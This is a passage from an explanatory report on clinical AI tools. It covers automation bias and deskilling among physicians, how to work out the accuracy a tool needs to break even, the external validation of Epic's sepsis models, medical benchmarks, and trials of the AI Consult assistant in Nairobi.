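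Anchoring is a broader tendency than automation bias: people stay close to the first information they receive, whether it comes from software, a colleague or a referral letter. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, although one piece of software can give the same bad advice in thousands of hospitals.

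Physicians also reject good advice, a tendency that *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion. The same person can follow bad advice and reject good advice. For *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues showed 259 doctors and medical students in Sweden 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Participants had 30 seconds to decide whether each ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities to favour the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

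| First answer | AI's diagnosis | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| Right | Wrong | 148 | 174 |
| Wrong | Right | 784 | 746 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 411 |

When participants were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer 54% of the time. The AI did not cause all of these changes, since participants also gave up 9% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they still ended with a wrong answer 49% of the time. The AI was right much more often than it was wrong, so participants missed 746 chances to correct a mistake but abandoned only 174 right answers after wrong advice. A hospital that worried only about automation bias would overlook the missed corrections, which were more common.

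### Wrong advice in a randomised trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half the physicians and left the recommendations for the other half unaltered. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations.

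Without knowing which group each physician was in, graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Across all six cases, physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the group with error-free recommendations and 76.1% in the other group.

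Because the researchers assigned the errors at random, the trial is good evidence that wrong advice caused the worse diagnoses. Twenty hours of training did not prevent the problem. Training may have reduced it, but as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with the flawed recommendations did worse than they would have alone.

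The 14-point loss also does not measure how much harm automation bias does in practice, where a tool should be wrong much less than half the time. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores fell by about 28 points on each. The same effect from a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases would lower the average score by 1.4 points.

Even that estimate depends on physicians reacting to a rare error as they do to a frequent one. A physician who sees three errors in six cases may become suspicious, while one who has read 200 good answers in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully and may be easier to mislead. But a physician on a ward can also examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, none of which is possible with a written case.

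*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial in working clinics, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. Their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. These results are some evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison could not have detected copying if the chatbot usually suggested what physicians would have written anyway. It also did not test what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

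### Whether experience protects

Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. They rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
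|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Because the experiment had a high error rate and put no real patients at risk, its figures don't predict how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

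Later studies mostly find that experience protects against automation bias, but they are small. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Among moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and among very experienced readers it did not change. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (October 2026), in which radiology residents read text descriptions of breast images, also found that more training was strongly protective.

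In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 21 clinicians using software that highlights signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right in none of four decisions (0%) and fully trained clinicians in four of six (67%), so the difference between the groups rests on very few decisions. Clinicians' confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong, so a hospital could not have found the errors by asking them how sure they were.

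The Swedish eardrum study is less reassuring about experience. Wrong advice reduced accuracy from 35% to 17% among medical students and from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of experience. The experienced doctors lost about as many percentage points as the students, and they were still more accurate because they had started out more accurate. Experience may also help less when clinicians ask an assistant about fields outside their own, as they often do.

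Most of these experiments concern commission errors. For omission errors, Sánchez cites a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests that people treat an unmarked image as a sign that nothing is wrong. A physician may treat the absence of a sepsis banner the same way.

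### Whether physicians learn from results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, using an invented disease and drug, that tested whether over-reliance corrects itself as physicians see what happens to their patients. In the first, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

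The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group would recover and 48% of the second. Physicians afterwards rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. Their average rating was 70 for the first group and 51 for the second.

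The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that did nothing. Patients recovered 70% of the time whether or not they took it. Physicians left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated on average, so they could have noticed that these patients recovered just as often. They still rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 47 for the others, when the correct answer was 0 for both.

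Vinas and colleagues consider whether the physicians had good reason to defer to the label. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these participants knew nothing else about the disease. Deferring may therefore have been sensible, particularly as nobody had told them that the system was experimental. This argument justifies their responses to the first few patients better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 results. AI's role is less certain. The team attributed every label to AI in both experiments, and had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without describing the labels as AI-based. Physicians may simply find it hard to unlearn a label from any source.

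Hospitals give physicians much poorer feedback than this. Results can take weeks to arrive, patients go home, and several treatments change at once. If physicians did not notice that a label was useless after 60 immediate results, a hospital can't count on them to notice that a tool is faulty through ordinary practice.

### How accurate a tool has to be

A tool that misleads physicians when it is wrong may still be worth having if it helps them enough when it is right. Let *u* be the probability that a physician is right on her own, *r* the probability that she is right with correct advice, and *w* the probability that she is right with wrong advice. If the tool's accuracy is *p*, the probability that she is right when using it is

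*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*.

The tool helps on average when this is greater than *u*. Subtracting *w* from both sides gives *p* × (*r* − *w*) > *u* − *w*, and therefore

*p* > (*u* − *w*)/(*r* − *w*).

If *u* is 0.75, *r* is 0.90 and *w* is 0.50, the break-even accuracy is 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%. A tool that is right 65% of the time would help this physician even though she is right 75% of the time without it, because she is right 90% of the time when its advice is correct and still right half the time when it is wrong.

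The break-even accuracy depends on the user as well as the tool. For a specialist who is right 85% of the time alone, with the same *r* and *w*, it rises to 87.5%. A tool with 80% accuracy would therefore help the first physician but make the specialist less accurate. The break-even accuracy also rises if users become less careful. If the first physician comes to trust the tool so much that *w* falls to 0.30, the tool has to be right 75% of the time to break even.

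In the study by Hedman and colleagues, participants were right 64% of the time alone, 83% with correct AI advice and 25% with wrong advice. At these rates, the break-even accuracy, above which the AI's advice improves overall accuracy, is 39/58, or 67%. The made-up AI in the study was right 86% of the time, and overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

The formula assumes that physicians working alone are equally accurate on the cases the tool gets right and the cases it gets wrong. In the Swedish study, however, participants working alone were right on 67% of the photographs that later came with correct advice but only 41% of those that came with wrong advice. Correct advice raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, to 83%, and wrong advice lowered it by 16, which puts the true break-even accuracy at 50%. Wrong advice does less damage on cases that physicians would often have got wrong anyway.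 The paper's figures are not entirely consistent, because its counts of individual answers give 78% with correct advice instead of 83%, which would put the break-even accuracy at about 61%.

#### Passing on average and harming a group

Even a tool that easily passes the test can harm some patients, because *p* is an average. Suppose a sepsis tool ignores older blood pressure readings, as the one in Mr. Hale's hospital does, and is therefore much less accurate for people whose pressure is usually high. With the same *u*, *r* and *w* as before, the results for 1,000 invented patients would be:

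| Usual blood pressure | Patients | Tool's accuracy | Physician alone | Physician with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 900 | 90% | 75% | 86% |
| High | 100 | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 86% | 75% | 84.4% |

The hospital would see a gain of more than nine points and might reasonably call the tool a success. But Mr. Hale and the other patients with high blood pressure would be better off if their physicians had never seen its output. The hospital could identify these patients from their charts and switch the tool off for them, but only if someone had calculated their results separately.

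Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, created this kind of concentrated error in the laboratory. Members of the public sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI's advice was right for five of the six types of sample and always wrong for the sixth, so it was right 83% of the time. In one experiment, people without AI misclassified 4% of the samples of the sixth type, compared with 35% for people with AI. On the other five types, the AI reduced errors from about 3% to 1%. The task was so easy without AI that the tool increased errors on average.

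### Countermeasures

Explanations don't reliably help clinicians reject wrong advice, as the experiments with heatmaps showed. Telling clinicians how likely the advice is to be wrong has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. This second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

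The ratings were averages of scores from three language models made by different developers. If all three share ChatGPT's mistake, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and may trust it more than if there had been no light. The models' job was probably easier in the trial than it would be in practice. Researchers planted the errors, which ChatGPT had not made itself, so similar models had a good chance of spotting them. Real errors are more likely to come from difficult cases or gaps in the literature, which can mislead every model at once. The trial also tested the two kinds of information together, so it can't show how much the benchmark figure contributed.

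Telling users how often an AI is wrong may reduce automation bias, and it requires no second model. In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. On the samples for which the AI was always wrong, these groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. The students told about the 20% error rate did better than those given no figure, at least in the second half of the task. The difference between the two groups given a figure could easily be due to chance.

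A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes had inconsistent results. In the second experiment, people who read it made errors on about 17% of the misleading samples, while people who did not read it made errors on 30%. In the third, the figures were 32% and 35%, with no clear difference. None of these warnings included the most useful fact, that the AI's errors all concerned the same type of sample. A developer or hospital can give such a specific warning only after finding out where the tool fails.

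Another approach is to have the physician record her own judgement before she sees the advice. This gives her something to compare it with, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weak. In Everett's trial, whether clinicians gave their own opinion before or after seeing the AI's made no clear difference. The Swedish participants had diagnosed every photograph themselves before seeing any advice, and they still abandoned more than half of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. They may not have remembered those answers, since the photographs came back in a different order. The method also takes time, and it can't help with an alert about something the physician had not considered.

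A second and possibly more valuable use of recording a first answer is to let a hospital count how often physicians change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, as Hedman and colleagues did. Without the first answer, a chart shows only that the physician and the tool agreed.

### Losing the ability to check

The break-even formula treats *u*, the physician's accuracy without the tool, as fixed. If her own skill declines over years of using the tool, which is called deskilling, *u* falls, and so does the accuracy the tool needs to break even. With *r* and *w* unchanged, a fall in *u* from 0.75 to 0.65 would lower the break-even accuracy from 62.5% to 37.5%. The tool would look more useful only because the physician had got worse without it. Unlike automation bias, which affects decisions made while the tool's advice is on the screen, deskilling shows when the physician works without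 the tool.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to mark suspicious growths. The centres then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 physicians were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

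They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterward, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for such differences, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower in the later period. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost identical in the two periods.

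The study had no comparison group of physicians who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 (including those with AI), so the physicians may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that physicians with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Allan Tucker of Brunel University adds that the endoscopy department went through major changes during the study.

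Physicians might also have shifted their attention. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, call this skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots growths, a physician may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills that people need when the tool fails. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had meant only to generate a hypothesis. They also suggested that deskilling could distort trials of AI. If physicians in the group without AI have lost skill by using it on other days, the trial will overestimate the tool's benefit.

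A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find deskilling. The researchers followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
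|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced physicians while they had it. Neither group was clearly better or worse after using it than before. The results don't rule out a small decline, and the inexperienced group might have been expected to improve anyway, since an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase.

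The two studies may be compatible. The Polish physicians were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian physicians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once physicians stop using the tool. The Norwegian study also left out growths under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones. Neither study provides much evidence about diagnosis or prescribing, where checking a recommendation takes different skills from spotting a growth on a screen.

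People can also keep making a tool's mistakes after they stop using it. After Vicente and Matute switched off the AI in their third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the samples it had always got wrong. The figure was 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never had AI. The warning had made little difference while the AI was on, but it seems to have reduced the errors people made afterwards. The experiment lasted about 13 minutes, so it can't show whether the effect persists.

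Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI and schedule periods of practice with the tool off. If the tool improves care, patients treated during those periods lose the benefit. Hospitals can avoid this by using simulations or past cases, where they can also include errors to see whether physicians catch them.

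## Validating a tool before and after purchase

If physicians tend to follow a tool's advice, the tool has to be right often enough to make up for the times it misleads them. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate the tool is on its own patients, but the figures in a developer's documents come from other hospitals. Testing can begin with the developer's data and extend to a randomised trial of patient outcomes, though few tools reach that stage.

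### Five steps of evidence

| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | The developer tests the tool on patients from the hospitals that supplied its data, usually ones it held back when fitting the formula. | Whether the inputs predict the outcome at all | Whether the tool works anywhere else |
| External validation | Researchers run the tool on patients from other hospitals. | Whether its accuracy carries over | Whether the buyer's hospital resembles those hospitals |
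| Local silent testing | The tool runs on the buyer's current patients, but staff do not see the output. | Accuracy, missing data and the number of alerts in this hospital | How staff will respond |
| Prospective use | Staff see the output, and the hospital records what they do and what happens next. | Workload, timing and response | Whether patients would have done as well without the tool |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or clinicians get the tool. | Its effect on care and on patients | Whether the effect holds elsewhere or for a later version |

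During silent testing, staff cannot see the alerts, so the alerts cannot affect the treatment and records used to judge their accuracy. Once staff can see them, if an alert leads a physician to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops organ failure, the record will show no sepsis and the alert will count as false. An alert can also be wrongly counted as correct if it prompts orders of antibiotics and cultures for a patient with a virus, because many researchers identify sepsis partly by looking for those orders.

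Accuracy often falls from one validation step to the next. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025), a review of sepsis tools, lists an AUROC of 0.97 for a system called TREWS on its developers' data and 0.88 in prospective use at five hospitals. Patients whose clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours also got treatment sooner. But the comparison included only patients monitored by TREWS, and those whose alerts were confirmed quickly may have been more obviously ill or on quieter wards. Showing that TREWS led to faster treatment would require a comparison with similar patients treated without it.

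### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model was a form of logistic regression, like the formula behind Mr. Hale's score. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's documentation gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites.

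In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 33% of the roughly 2,500 patients who had sepsis and missed about 1,700. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Version 1 also performed poorly outside Michigan. Patel and colleagues combined three studies of it, covering 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients, and got a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval is below Epic's range. Results at individual sites ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Developers' figures are sometimes more accurate. For Epic's deterioration index, which predicts transfers to intensive care and deaths, the pooled AUROC was 0.79, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80. A hospital could not have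 known in advance which of the two models would perform as Epic reported.

One problem with version 1 was that its inputs included antibiotic orders. An order for antibiotics, like one for a lactate test, often means that a physician already suspects a serious infection. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis. Physicians suspect it in 70 of them and order antibiotics, which pushes those patients' scores over the alert threshold. The model also flags 10 of the other 30 before anyone suspects sepsis. Its sensitivity over the whole stay is 80%, but it flagged only 10 of those 80 patients before a physician had acted.

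*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

A tool with low accuracy may still be useful. At a public hospital in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to usual care or to care with a sepsis warning based on Epic's model. Patients in the warning group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. An accuracy study could not have detected this benefit. The hospital sent the warning to a pharmacist as well as to the treating team, however, and the pharmacist may have accounted for much of the difference. Because the trial took place in only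 one emergency department, other hospitals may not get the same benefit.

### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can have it adjusted using their own past patients' records. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

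*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test so far. The test covers 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, in four health systems, all of which had adjusted the model to their own patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

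| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | PPV, counting each encounter once | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

Version 2 is better than version 1, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14% at the same four sites. It also depends less on physicians' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

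The thresholds differ so much that one hospital's setting could be badly wrong for another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have missed well over 40% of its cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before admission. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The mix of other patients probably matters too. A typical encounter at Emory or MetroHealth lasted about five hours, so many of the patients without sepsis soon went home, and a model can easily tell them from seriously ill patients. Mr. Hale is a harder case because he was already on a ward.

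The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not back, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

Staff could see version 2's alerts during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate by prompting the orders that helped define a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the hospitals introduced version 2. The researchers did not set out to measure whether the model saved lives.

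### Counting patients or counting alerts

Two very different figures are cited for the 2021 Michigan study, and both are correct. A positive predictive value of 12% means about eight flagged patients for every one with sepsis, counting each patient once over the whole stay. Papareddy and colleagues' review gives about 109 alerts for every true case, because that figure includes repeated alerts and is based on whether sepsis followed within four hours.

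Two invented patients show how the choice works. A tool scores each of them every hour.

| | Hours with a score above the threshold | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 9, 10 and 15 | Begins at hour 20 |
| Patient B | 3, 8, 14, 21 and 30 | Never |

Patient A develops sepsis and patient B does not. A patient-level evaluation uses patient A's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis and patient B's highest score at any time. Both exceed the threshold, giving one true alert and one false alert, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 50%. In a prediction-level evaluation, each score above the threshold is a separate alert, which is true only if sepsis begins within the next eight hours. Only one of the eight alerts, patient A's at hour 15, meets this criterion, so the PPV is 12.5%. If every high score interrupts the physician on the ward, only one in eight of those interruptions is a true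 alert.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both calculations for version 2, from when it ran silently in three Boston-area hospitals. Both used the same patients and threshold. At the patient level, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. At the prediction level, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

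The patient-level method favours the tool. It ignores patient A's early alerts, and patients without sepsis have little time to trigger a false alert. Their median stay in these hospitals was under five hours, while patients with sepsis stayed for about a week.

Many hospitals mute an alert for several hours after it appears. If the tool is muted for eight hours after patient A's alert at hour 9, no one sees the alert at hour 15, which is the only one that counts as true. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Muting reduces interruptions, but a hospital that plans to use it should test the tool with muting on.

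Prediction-level figures also have weaknesses. Patient A's alert at hour 9 counts as false because it came 11 hours before sepsis, but a physician might have welcomed it. The choice of time window can affect the result as much as the choice of tool. In Houston, the PPV of version 1 was 7.6% when the researchers counted sepsis within six hours of an alert and 31.4% when they counted it at any point in the stay. Patient-level figures suit a committee that wants to put each high-risk patient on a watch list once, but prediction-level figures are better for judging alerts that interrupt people.

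The prediction-level AUROCs differ between the two studies of version 2. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window. One likely reason for the difference is that the Boston hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients. But the PPVs, which matter more to the staff who get the alerts, are almost the same, at 3% to 5% in one study and 4% in the other.

A silent test can also show where a tool performs poorly. Among patients over 69 in Boston, the model's patient-level AUROC was 0.75, and it flagged about a third of those who did not have sepsis. Mr. Hale is 71, so a hospital that knew only the overall AUROC of 0.86 would have overestimated the model's performance for patients like him.

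### Exam scores and safety benchmarks

Language-model assistants do not produce a score that researchers can compare with a diagnosis, so developers have often reported results on medical licensing exams. These results are weak evidence about clinical work because exam questions, like other written cases, supply the relevant facts, and they often list the possible answers. In the hospital, the assistant has to find the facts about Mr. Hale in an incomplete chart, without a list of antibiotics to choose from. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) similarly criticizes newer tests because most assume that the information is complete and does not change during the conversation.

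High scores can also come from something other than medical skill. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) cite research in which models did well on questions about medical images without being given the images. The researchers also trained two models on their benchmark's public cases. Both models got nearly perfect scores on those cases but not on a set the researchers had kept private. A buyer should therefore give more weight to results on questions the developer could not have seen.

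Newer benchmarks use open questions and detailed marking schemes. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations with clinicians, each with its own marking scheme written by physicians. Its scores include a correction for length because longer answers can sway automated graders.

NOHARM, by Wu and colleagues, is the most useful benchmark for judging safety. It has 100 cases based on questions that primary care physicians at Stanford sent to specialists. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. The benchmark can therefore count both missing tests and dangerous prescriptions as errors. In a 2026 update covering 20 general models and four clinical search assistants, following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases,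 depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The clinical assistants did best as a group.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a reviewing physician can easily overlook. The true figure may be lower, since the automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Still, NOHARM can give a physician a rough idea of whether an answer is complete, which an exam score cannot.

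In a randomised study by the same researchers, 101 physicians wrote plans for these cases. They did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources but still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Plans that included all of those recommendations would have outscored both GPT-5.4 and the plans the physicians actually wrote. So an assistant's benchmark score does not predict how good a physician's plan will be when she uses the assistant.

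Software that acts in the patient record needs a harder test. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives AI agents 100 tasks in a working record system, such as reviewing results, prescribing and writing notes, with an average of 27 actions per task. In May 2026, the best model completed 46% of the tasks on its first attempt. An agent that gets each action right 97% of the time will get 27 in a row right only 44% of the time (0.97²⁷). Newer models may do better, but the way errors compound over long tasks is a reason to have a physician sign off between steps.

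### AI Consult in Nairobi

AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has more evidence from working clinics than most assistants. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who train for about four years and diagnose and prescribe independently.

The first version of Penda's tool gave advice when a clinician pressed a button. Penda's own staff reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records and judged 115 (7.8%) to contain harmful recommendations. If that rate is right, the chance that 100 cases would contain no harmful advice is about 3 in 10,000. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards, so a hospital that reads "no unsafe outputs" in a developer's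 report should ask who judged the outputs and how.

Clinicians put 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations into their final notes, in whole or in part. Follow-up found no patients who were harmed. In 62% of all records, clinicians changed nothing after reading the advice.

Penda then rebuilt the tool to check every visit in the background and interrupt only for serious problems. In a study that OpenAI paid for, Korom and colleagues linked this version to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. The physicians who counted the errors saw only the clinicians' notes, and an assistant that prompts people to record missing details will make notes look better even if the care is the same. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

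*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The trial randomised clinicians, although randomising patients would have been simpler, because a clinician who learned from the tool with one patient would have used that knowledge with the next. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

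Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause up to one more. However, experts were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes appropriate when the clinician had used AI Consult.

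Better notes without clearly better outcomes could mean that the earlier study measured documentation more than care, or that the trial was too small. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and the researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Some benefits might also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports on a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with leading her to a baby's heart defect, which she said she "would have missed on any other day."

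The tool may have had less effect because clinicians often did not fully follow its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The trial offered no rewards for using the tool. The trial is good evidence that installing AI Consult in a well-run urban network does not greatly reduce treatment failures, but much weaker evidence about clinics with lower standards of care, where there is more to improve. It tested GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

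### Whether testing can replace understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin and warfarin, the drug Mr. Hale takes, for decades before anyone knew how they worked. By the same argument, if trials show that patients do better when physicians use a sepsis model, a physician can rely on it without knowing why it gave a score of 68.

The argument has some merit, but differences between software and drugs weaken it. A tablet acts on bodies, which are much alike in Michigan and Georgia, whereas a sepsis model uses records, which depend on how quickly the laboratory returns a blood count and what the nurses enter. This is partly why one model needed a threshold of 14 in one health system and 37 in another.

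Software can also change after it is tested, unlike a drug such as warfarin, which has been the same molecule since the 1950s. Epic replaced its sepsis model after four years, and a developer can change the language model behind an assistant in an afternoon. The new version may be better on average, but a trial of the old version cannot show what new mistakes it makes.

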